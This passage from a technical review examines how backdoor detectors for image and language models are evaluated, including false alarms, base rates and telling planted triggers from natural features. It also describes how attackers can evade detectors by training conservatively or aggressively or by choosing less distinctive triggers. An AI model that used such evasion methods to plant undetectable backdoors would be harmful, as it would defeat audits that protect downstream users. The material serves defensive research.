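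The team also has to check that each backdoor works. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps a backdoored model only if it scores above 0.6 on a standard accuracy measure for ordinary images and below 0.05 for triggered ones. For each combination of two datasets and two architectures, it tests 18 clean models and 18 for each of three attack types, or 288 models in total. Discarding failed attacks makes sense when the task is to check finished models, since a backdoor that doesn't work does little harm. But it would hide missed detections in a test of dataset checks, because the rows are poisoned whether or not the model learned the trigger.

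The team needs two separate groups of clean control models, one to set the threshold and one to measure the false alarm rate. If it used the same models for both, the measured rate would probably be too low, because the threshold would fit the peculiarities of those models. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) similarly tunes detection thresholds on models outside its main test set. Its benchmark has more than 6,000 backdoored and over 700 clean models.

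A threshold set on a separate group of clean models can still cause false alarms if those models are too similar to each other. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) set such a threshold for a statistic computed from a language model's weights. When the learning rate changed, the statistic flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, it flagged none.

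The backdoored test models should also vary, especially in poisoning rate, trigger size and how intensively the attacker trained them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports detection accuracies of 54% for UNICORN and 72% for BTI-DBF when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The detectors' original papers reported 95% and 100%, respectively, with 5% poisoned. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the drop.

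Some of the clean control models should be trained on data with a feature that strongly predicts the outcome for a legitimate reason. Suppose one employer repays its workers' loans directly from their wages, so applicants with its referral code almost never default. A model trained on untampered data will rely heavily on that code. If no control model has such a feature, the team may set the threshold too low, and its measured false alarm rate won't cover the clean models that most resemble backdoored ones. The team should report the false alarm rate for these controls separately.

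### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used planted signals to test whether explanations reveal a dependence that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained image classifiers on three tasks: assigning hand X-rays to five age groups, with about 12,300 training images; grading arthritis from about 5,800 knee X-rays; and telling ten breeds of dog apart. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, a much deeper standard network.

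The researchers planted three signals: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They added each signal only to training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Adding the signal to another image then changes the prediction, much as a backdoor would, although no attacker was involved.

To confirm this, Adebayo and colleagues measured each model's spurious score. For a signal $c$ that marks class $j$, it is

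$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\bigl(f(T_c(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

where $T_c$ adds the signal to an image. This is the attack success rate on images that the model would otherwise have put in a different class. A model counted as reliant on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The experiments covered four attribution methods. The simplest uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

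Each method produces a map of the image, and Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They defined three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares a reliant model's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps of a reliant model and a normal model for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because the user would see nothing unusual about the reliant model.
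- The false alarm measure compares the two models' maps for images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal model would look as if it relied on the signal. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

The table gives the range across the four attribution methods for the hospital tag.

| Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
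| Known-signal detection | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm, compared with the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that attributions can reveal a visible signal if the user knows what to look for, but not an unknown one. The results for stripes were similar. For the blurred background, the methods did poorly even when the signal was known.

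In the bottom row, a normal model's map often highlights the tag about as clearly as a reliant model's map does, even though the normal model ignores the tag. With plain gradients on dog images, the normal model's map was slightly closer to the ideal (0.76) than the reliant model's (0.71). Guided backpropagation gave the highest value for every measure and task, so it was the best method for finding a known signal and also the most prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such methods produce maps that hardly depend on the network's later layers, which would explain why the two models' maps look so alike.

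These measures are average similarities. Nobody set a threshold or counted how many models would cross it, so they don't give error rates. The cause-for-concern results are also hard to interpret. By the paper's rule of thumb, similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. All the methods except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps of the reliant and normal models differed on ordinary images. Two normal models trained from different seeds might differ just as much, but the main results don't include that comparison.

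### Why it helped to know the signal

A user who suspects the hospital tag can collect images with the tag, or add it to images without one, then compute attributions for the class that the tag indicates and check whether they highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues stress that the choice of images and the choice of class both matter. A user who has never thought of the tag will probably examine ordinary images, where the attributions highlight bones and joints. This is the blind spot on clean inputs described earlier for the loan model.

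Knowing the signal doesn't prevent false alarms, because a normal model's attribution map may highlight the tag too. But a user who knows the signal can test the model directly by adding the tag to many images and counting how often the prediction changes, as the researchers did to calculate the spurious score. That test gives clearer evidence of dependence than an attribution map does. Attributions would be most useful for suggesting which signal to test, but they did badly at this.

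Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, TCAV results, or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples, such as images with stripes.

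Without a warning, the median rating for a reliant model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV but stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad. A general warning was not enough to make attribution maps useful, even though SmoothGrad had scored 0.49 to 0.76 for known-signal detection of the tag.

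### Replacing the user with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence that people and similarity measures miss. They trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the model that produced it was reliant or normal. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models that were not used in its training. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

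They first showed why the earlier measures are hard to interpret, using artificial attribution maps for an imaginary reliant model and an imaginary normal one. In the ideal version, the reliant model's maps highlighted a planted stripe and the normal model's highlighted the object. In another version, all the maps were random noise. The cause for concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. The new score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise.

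In the main experiment, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models for each planted signal. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier and explanations from the other 30 to test it. The models classified simple shapes from two artificial image collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients. "Unrelated images" contained no planted signal and came from classes that the signal didn't mark.

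| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always identify a reliant model from a single map of an unrelated image. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of the signal in these maps. The same models had cause-for-concern scores between 0.81 and 0.85, so by the earlier rule of thumb their maps would be too similar to raise suspicion.

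The two papers largely agree that people have trouble detecting unknown signals from explanations, but they disagree about whether the explanations contain the information needed to detect them. Cardozo and colleagues have good evidence for their position on this. A high similarity score can't prove that two sets of maps are indistinguishable, because a classifier may be able to tell them apart using a small but consistent difference.

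But their classifier had learned from 140 models, half of which relied on the same signal it was later tested on, whereas a screener may have to find an unknown signal. Cardozo and colleagues say that the classifier needs sufficient prior knowledge. A harder test would be to train it on models with squares and stripes and then test it on models with noise. Pitzalis and colleagues got uneven results on unfamiliar adapters, which suggests that the classifier's accuracy could fall a long way in such a test.

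The scores also combine false alarms and missed detections into one figure. All the normal models for a given signal came from the same training procedure, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would treat a clean model trained on different data. It might flag any model that differs from the normal ones it was trained on.

### Visible marks attract attributions

Later experiments support the finding that attributions can highlight a signal the model ignores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it gave no information about the label. A third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 models on each version,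 using five random splits of the data and five seeds per split.

The networks trained on the uneven version used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to test images and applied five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP. For each image, they divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image.

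This ratio rose sharply when the watermark was present, even for models trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variance in the ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly respond to conspicuous structures in the image.

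A screener who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore learn little unless clean control models gave different results for the same images. With two equally large groups, 3% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between their means, which is too small to judge from one image but might show up in an average over many images and models. The watermark was a weaker shortcut than most backdoors, since it pointed to the wrong class in a fifth of the training images. A trigger that nearly always determines the label could have a larger effect.

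Two other tests with planted shortcuts fit the distinction between images with and without the signal. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognize sheep by a patch added to the images, and then misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified images and did not reveal the patch's role. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarized attributions over recognizable regions of many images, with more success. It found shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images, including some shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. This approach is promising for visible patches, but a blurred background or faint noise has no separate region that would stand out in the summary.

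### Changing how intensively the attacker trains

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, point out that most benchmarks use backdoors planted with standard training settings, although an attacker can choose others. The team tested three detectors on models that classify film reviews by sentiment or detect hate speech. None of the detectors uses attributions, but the experiment is relevant to any method tuned on a collection of example models.

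PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger by using gradients to search for text that makes the model give the wrong label. The third detector is a meta classifier trained on 100 example models, half of them backdoored. Its only inputs are simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and standard deviation.

Yan and colleagues planted backdoors at three training intensities. Moderate training used 3% poisoned data and a learning rate of 0.00001, and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training used only 0.5% poisoned data and half the learning rate, and stopped at the same success rate. Aggressive training also used 3% poisoned data, but with five times the moderate learning rate and 200 passes through the data. Accuracy on clean text was about the same in all cases.

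The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught. The Electra and RoBERTa models detect hate speech, and their trigger is a sentence. The Llama models classify film reviews, and their trigger is a single word.

| Model and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
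| Electra-Base, meta classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, meta classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, meta classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

The main experiment used a smaller RoBERTa model and covered 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector. Conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In one of the exceptions, DBS remained accurate at every training intensity when the trigger in the hate speech data was one rare word, which is easy to reconstruct.

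Conservative and aggressive training defeat the detectors for different reasons. A conservative attacker stops as soon as the backdoor works well enough, so the model is less certain of the target label when the trigger is present. In one case Yan and colleagues examined, the model's loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. Even if the search finds the trigger, the detector may not recognize it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar text, so the search has no gradient to follow. Aggressive training also moves the weights so far that the model no longer resembles any of the meta classifier's examples.

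These figures measure only missed detections. Yan and colleagues measured false alarms on 140 models from the TrojAI programme, half of them clean. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS flagged 17%, and the meta classifier flagged none. But those models came from a standard benchmark, so the test doesn't show how often these detectors would flag clean models with unusual training settings.

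That gap matters if someone tries to repair the meta classifier. Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained backdoored models to its training examples. If all the clean examples were moderately trained, the classifier could learn to flag any model with large weight changes, whether or not it had a backdoor. Khilar's false alarms after a change of learning rate show that this risk is real. The examples should therefore include clean models trained at every intensity used for the backdoored ones.

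### When few models have backdoors

Benchmarks often contain as many backdoored models as clean ones, or more. In actual use, backdoored models are probably rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Let $\pi$ be the share of models with a backdoor, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\,a}$$

Suppose a public repository holds 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

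The detector is still useful for deciding what to examine first, since a flagged model is about 19 times as likely to have a backdoor as one chosen at random. But the repository couldn't reasonably delete models or accuse their makers on this evidence alone. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% and the detection rate stayed at 95%, about half of the alarms would be correct. Checking the flagged models with a second detector that has the original error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.9% to about 27%, if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. But two methods that both summarize attributions would probably make many of the same mistakes.

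The proportion of backdoored models in a test set also affects some measures of performance. The main test set in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* has 4,850 backdoored models and 426 clean ones. The paper reports average precision, which summarizes how many of the highest-scoring models are backdoored. A random ranking would score about 0.92 on this set. The paper also reports true and false positive rates, which don't depend on the proportion of backdoored models.

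### Testing many features at once

An analyst who compares a suspect model with clean controls usually checks every feature. Suppose a model has 100 features, and the analyst sets the threshold for each feature's importance statistic so that only 1% of clean models exceed it. If the features vary independently, the analyst will flag at least one feature in $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of clean models. With the 121 features in the network-traffic data, the figure would be 70%.

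A simple correction is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features. Testing each of the 100 features at the 0.01% level keeps the false alarm rate for the whole model at or below 1%, whether or not the features are independent. However, the stricter test misses more backdoors. Suppose a feature's statistic is normally distributed across clean models, and a backdoor raises it by four standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 1% level has a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations and would detect about 92% of such backdoors. At the 0.01% level, the threshold is 3.89 and the test would detect only about 54%.

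The analyst could instead calculate one score per model, such as the largest deviation of any feature, and compare it with the same score in the clean controls. This accounts for the number of features and any correlation between them. If the threshold is the highest score among 19 clean controls, a new clean model has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it, because all 20 models are equally likely to have the highest score. This assumes that the new model's training data and settings come from the same source as those of the controls. The comparison also has to account for any other choices the analyst makes after seeing the results, such as which clusters to compare or which summary statistic to use.

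### Small samples of clean models

If a detector flags none of 20 clean models, its true false alarm rate may still be well above zero. With a true rate of $a$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent models is $(1-a)^n$. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$a = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 20$ the limit is about 14%. For the six clean models that Khilar's corrected statistic passed, it is 39%, so a detector that flags more than a third of clean models could have produced the same result. The limit is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is reasonably large.

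The formula uses the number of separate models, because running a detector again on the same model adds much less information than testing a new one. In each setting, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tests ten clean and ten backdoored models, and runs the detectors five times on each with different seeds. If a detector raised no false alarms in the 50 runs on clean models, treating the runs as independent would give an upper limit of about 6% on its false alarm rate. With ten separate models, the limit is about 26%.

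When there are some false alarms, even a modest sample shows whether the problem is serious. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which tests another way of checking finished models, reports 12 false alarms among 48 clean ones. That is a rate of 25%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 15% to 39% for a sample of this size. The true range is probably wider because the models share a few architectures and datasets, and the false alarms were not spread evenly. The paper's repair procedure reduced the accuracy of the wrongly flagged models by 2.7 percentage points on average and by at most 4.7. Two other repair methods, applied to clean models without any detection step, reduced accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average.

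To show that a false alarm rate is below 1%, a screener needs to test 299 clean models without a single false alarm. Showing that it is below 0.1%, the rate at which about half of the repository's alarms would be correct, takes nearly 3,000. A screener could train that many models on a loan table in a day, since each may take seconds, but training that many large language models would be prohibitively expensive.

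## Telling a planted trigger from a natural feature

Suppose a screener finds that a loan model relies heavily on one referral code. A branch employee may have planted the code with invented records, or it may belong to an employer that repays its workers' loans from their wages, so it really does predict repayment. The attributions could look the same in both cases. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can tell such cases apart without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

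### The indistinguishability argument

A feature here is any function $\phi$ that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest. For example, one feature returns 1 for images that contain cat ears, and another for images with a red square in the corner. By this definition, every trigger is a feature, because some function returns 1 exactly when the trigger is present.

The next premise is that features in untampered data can act as triggers. If a model has learned to associate a pattern with a class, anyone can push its predictions toward that class by adding the pattern to other inputs. The last premise is that an attacker can choose a trigger that could plausibly have occurred in the data anyway.

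Now imagine two histories of the same loan table. In one, 250 workers at a real company borrowed money and repaid it. In the other, an employee invented those 250 records. If the rows are identical, any program that receives only the table must give the same verdict both times. Attributions don't help, because the program computes them from a model trained on the same rows. Something from outside the table has to break the tie, such as knowledge of what clean records look like or of how attackers behave. (Pichler and colleagues prove a statistical version of this limit.)

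The argument doesn't imply that detection always fails. It implies that a detector works only when its assumptions hold, and Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defences:

- Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design poison that doesn't separate.
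- Methods that reconstruct the trigger usually assume that it is small or has some other simple form. An attacker can use a larger object that still looks ordinary.
- Some defences assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label poison can violate this, since its labels are correct.
- Some certified defences, which prove that a limited number of poisoned rows can't change a prediction, assume that a model can do well using only features that occur in more examples than the attacker can alter. In real data, many useful features occur in only a few examples.

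### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

To illustrate a plausible trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture from another class. A person might notice that too many of the cats wear hats, but only if they knew roughly how often cats wear hats in ordinary photographs. The example therefore supports the argument, although the hats were only somewhat realistic and a careful viewer might have spotted the editing.

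The second example requires no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". This is less convincing as a backdoor than a hat that makes a classifier label a dog as a cat, because the edited picture does contain a tennis ball, so the label is partly right.

They also cite deer antlers, which they say make models more likely to answer "deer" when added to other images. The original experiment, in *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), used a scanner that stimulates individual neurons and then searches for a pattern that makes a network choose a particular class. On some clean CIFAR-10 networks, the scanner found patterns that made the network classify up to 80% of inputs as "deer". The patterns looked like antlers, which most deer in the dataset have, but nobody added real antlers to the images. The result shows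 that a clean model can contain something very like a trigger. To tell such a natural feature from a planted trigger, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the pattern also occurs in clean images of the target class.

### The same effect, a different origin

A broader survey suggests that such cases are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 downloaded models that they took to be clean. They found 315 natural backdoors, their term for triggers that nobody planted, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one network misclassify 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the target class. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of test reviews.

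Tao and colleagues found these triggers by optimization, so a patch need not resemble anything in the training data. A natural backdoor is therefore not always a natural feature, meaning a pattern that occurs in untampered data. Tao and colleagues attribute most natural backdoors to the composition of the dataset, which would explain why a word from the name of a film review website affects a film review model.

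One definition of a backdoor vulnerability applies regardless of the trigger's origin. It includes the usual conditions of a working trigger and good accuracy on ordinary inputs, and adds only that a person would still classify the altered inputs as before. Planted and natural triggers can both meet these conditions, and an attacker can exploit either.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. That is true of the effect on the model but not of the origin, because someone either invented the 250 loan records or didn't, even if no one can tell which from the table. A lender who only wants a safe model may not care about the origin, since any applicant who can forge the code is a problem either way. But the lender does need to know it before dismissing the employee or deleting the records of what may be 250 real customers.

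### Assuming the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and they measure a feature's strength by how much the model changes when its training set contains one more example with that feature.

Let $S$ be the training set. The support of a feature, $\Phi(S)$, is the set of training examples that have it. For a planted trigger, this includes all the poisoned examples. Let $f(z; S')$ be the output for example $z$ of a model trained on a subset $S'$. They use the margin, which is the score of the example's labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. For a poisoned example, the labelled class is the one the attacker chose. The feature's output function is

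$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\bigl[f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\bigr]\Bigr]$$

In words, train many models on random subsets that each contain exactly $k$ examples with the feature. Then average their margins on other examples that have the feature but were not in their training data. The strength at $k$ is the change from one more such example:

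$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

To estimate this for a known trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and changed their labels to one class. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset. For each image and each value of $k$, they averaged the outputs of the models that had trained on exactly $k$ poisoned images but not on that image. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with $k$, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

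A random half of the data contains about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, and about 95% of the models would have been trained on between 228 and 272 of them, so the experiment measures the slope of $g_\phi$ only near the middle of its range. The small CIFAR-10 networks took about 40 seconds each to train, so 16 graphics processors could train all 100,000 in about a day.

Feature strength differs from attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes to one prediction of a fixed trained model. In the penalized linear loan model described earlier, the trigger's weight is $w = \frac{m}{m+c}\,r$ with $m$ poisoned rows. Let $r = 8$ and $c = 10$. With 10 poisoned rows the weight is 4, and one more row raises it by 0.19. With 250 poisoned rows the weight is about 7.7, and one more row raises it by 0.0012. The trigger's attribution nearly doubles between the two cases, while its strength,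 the increase from one more poisoned row, falls by a factor of about 160.

### Searching for the poisoned images

A screener doesn't know which images have the trigger, so the search has to consider every possible group. Khaddaj and colleagues make this feasible with datamodels, which approximate the output for each image $z$ as a sum of weights, one for each image in the training subset. The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much including image $i$ in training changes the output for $z$. For a feature that $p$ of the $n$ images have, the strength is then approximately

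$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi} w_{z,i}\right)$$

A feature's strength is the average influence that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average influence of all other images on them. If a poisoned image raises the output for other poisoned images by 0.02 on average, and a clean image raises it by 0.0001, the trigger's strength is 0.0199. The detector searches for the group of images whose shared feature has the greatest strength.

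Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group of size $p$ is exactly the set of poisoned images if two assumptions hold. The datamodels must have an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the trigger must be stronger by a margin $\delta$ than every other feature with the same number of supporting images. The margin has to satisfy

$$\delta > 2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$$

for some constant $C$.

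This condition is hard to satisfy if any group of images can count as a feature, as Khaddaj and colleagues' basic definition allows. For example, a group could contain 749 of the 750 poisoned images and one clean image. If poisoned images influence one another equally and clean images have no influence, this group is only about 0.3% weaker than the group of all 750 poisoned images. The margin $\delta$ can't exceed that difference, but the required margin grows with $p$. They note that in practice one would restrict the definition to a class of valid features, but someone then has to decide which features are valid.

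The practical algorithm also lacks the guarantee, because the screener doesn't know $p$ and an exact search would take too long. The algorithm instead tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size it starts with a random group, swaps images in and out as long as the total improves, and repeats this from 1,000 random starts. An image's score depends on how often it ends up in the final groups, with smaller groups counting for more. The screener removes the highest-scoring 10% of images and retrains.

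The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after different defences. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. The "altered" clean-label attacks also distort the images to make their real content harder to learn from.

| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
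|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label 1 | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label 2 | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label 3 | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label 4 | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, altered | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, plain | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
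| Clean-label, plain | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The method worked against all eight attacks, but it clearly beat inverse self-paced learning only on the two plain clean-label ones. It reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the 50,000 images were poisoned, it removed 5,000 images, including at least 4,250 clean ones, a false alarm rate of at least 8.6%. The experiments included no unpoisoned dataset, where every deletion would be a false alarm.

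To check the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to estimate the trigger's strength at each training image. The estimates were higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven of eight experiments. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because it compares the trigger's effect on different images rather than the strengths of different features. The search algorithm's scores, which don't use the true list, had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96.

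The exception was the second dirty-label attack, with an AUROC of 0.609. A random half of that dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the model to learn the trigger so well that more examples made no difference. The strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack succeeded 96% of the time. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. They diagnosed the problem by plotting the output against the number of poisoned images, which a screener couldn't do. A screener could try several subset sizes, but each would require training another large set of models.

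### When a natural feature is stronger

Khaddaj and colleagues consider the objection that some natural feature may be stronger than the planted one. They reply that such a feature would be a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

The reply works best for someone who cares only about the most exploitable feature, but it is incomplete even then. An effective trigger needs a large rise from $g_\phi(0)$ to $g_\phi(p)$. This guarantees a steep slope somewhere between 0 and $p$, but not necessarily at the point where the detector measures it. In the second dirty-label attack, the curve was almost flat there. A feature with a steeper slope at that point may therefore be a less effective trigger.

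A stronger natural feature may also be harmless or useful. Khaddaj and colleagues give photographs of a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each additional photograph. A screener who deleted the images with the strongest feature might remove the breed from the training data and leave the attacker's trigger in place.

It also makes practical sense to single out the planted trigger, because the attacker knows what it is, can produce it and plans to use it. Suppose the employer's referral code affects the loan model more than code 417 does, but the lender confirms that the applicant works for the company before accepting the referral code. An applicant can't exploit the referral code, whereas anyone can write 417 on the form.

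Another objection is that a weak backdoor can still do harm. The weakest attack in the table succeeded on only 15.7% of images, but if an attacker could submit different images, each with that chance independently, 14 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The strongest-feature method reduced this attack's success rate to 0.9%, so a low success rate doesn't by itself hide a trigger from the search. Detection depends on whether the trigger's slope is steeper than those of natural features, so an attacker could try to evade it by using a less distinctive trigger.

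Weak backdoors also make run-time screening harder. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that looks for disagreement between a language model and a smaller draft model that predicts its next words. In its main tests, the backdoors almost always worked, and at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked clean. If a trigger works only some of the time, the failed attempts look like normal use, which leaves fewer chances to detect it.

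### EX-RAY: comparing a trigger with the target class

Scanners that reconstruct triggers often raise false alarms because they find natural features instead of planted triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model in which a small patch caused the model to classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. A scanner that reports every small, effective patch would call this model backdoored.

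EX-RAY checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes. If so, it treats the trigger as natural. It makes this comparison using neurons in a late layer of the network.

Let $g$ be the part of the network up to that layer and $h$ the rest. For a victim image $x_v$ and a target image $x_t$, the program looks for the smallest mask $M$, a list with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, such that

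$$h\bigl(g(x_v)\,(1-M) + g(x_t)\,M\bigr) = \text{target}$$

$$h\bigl(g(x_t)\,(1-M) + g(x_v)\,M\bigr) = \text{victim}$$

Copying the selected activations from the junco to the hummingbird must make the network output "junco", and copying them in the other direction must make it output "hummingbird". Both directions have to work because a trigger can change the output by suppressing features of the victim class as well as by adding features of the target class.

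The program finds one mask $M_1$ for victim and target images, and another mask $M_2$ for victim images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \cdot \min\Bigl(\sum M_1,\; \sum M_2\Bigr)$$

Suppose $M_1$ selects 20 neurons, $M_2$ selects 12, and they share 10. The overlap is 83% of the smaller mask, so the trigger counts as natural if the threshold $\beta$ is 0.7. If the overlap is too small, a further check uses each mask in place of the other, and the trigger still counts as natural if these swaps change the answers as intended.

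Liu and colleagues used EX-RAY to check the alarms that ABS raised on models from the TrojAI programme. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Models (backdoored, clean) | Missed detections, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | False alarms, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons (276, 552) | 8% | 28% | 39% | 3% |
| Round 2, filters (276, 552) | 6% | 26% | 53% | 6% |
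| Round 3, polygons (252, 504) | 7% | 21% | 41% | 9% |
| Round 3, filters (252, 504) | 15% | 41% | 66% | 8% |
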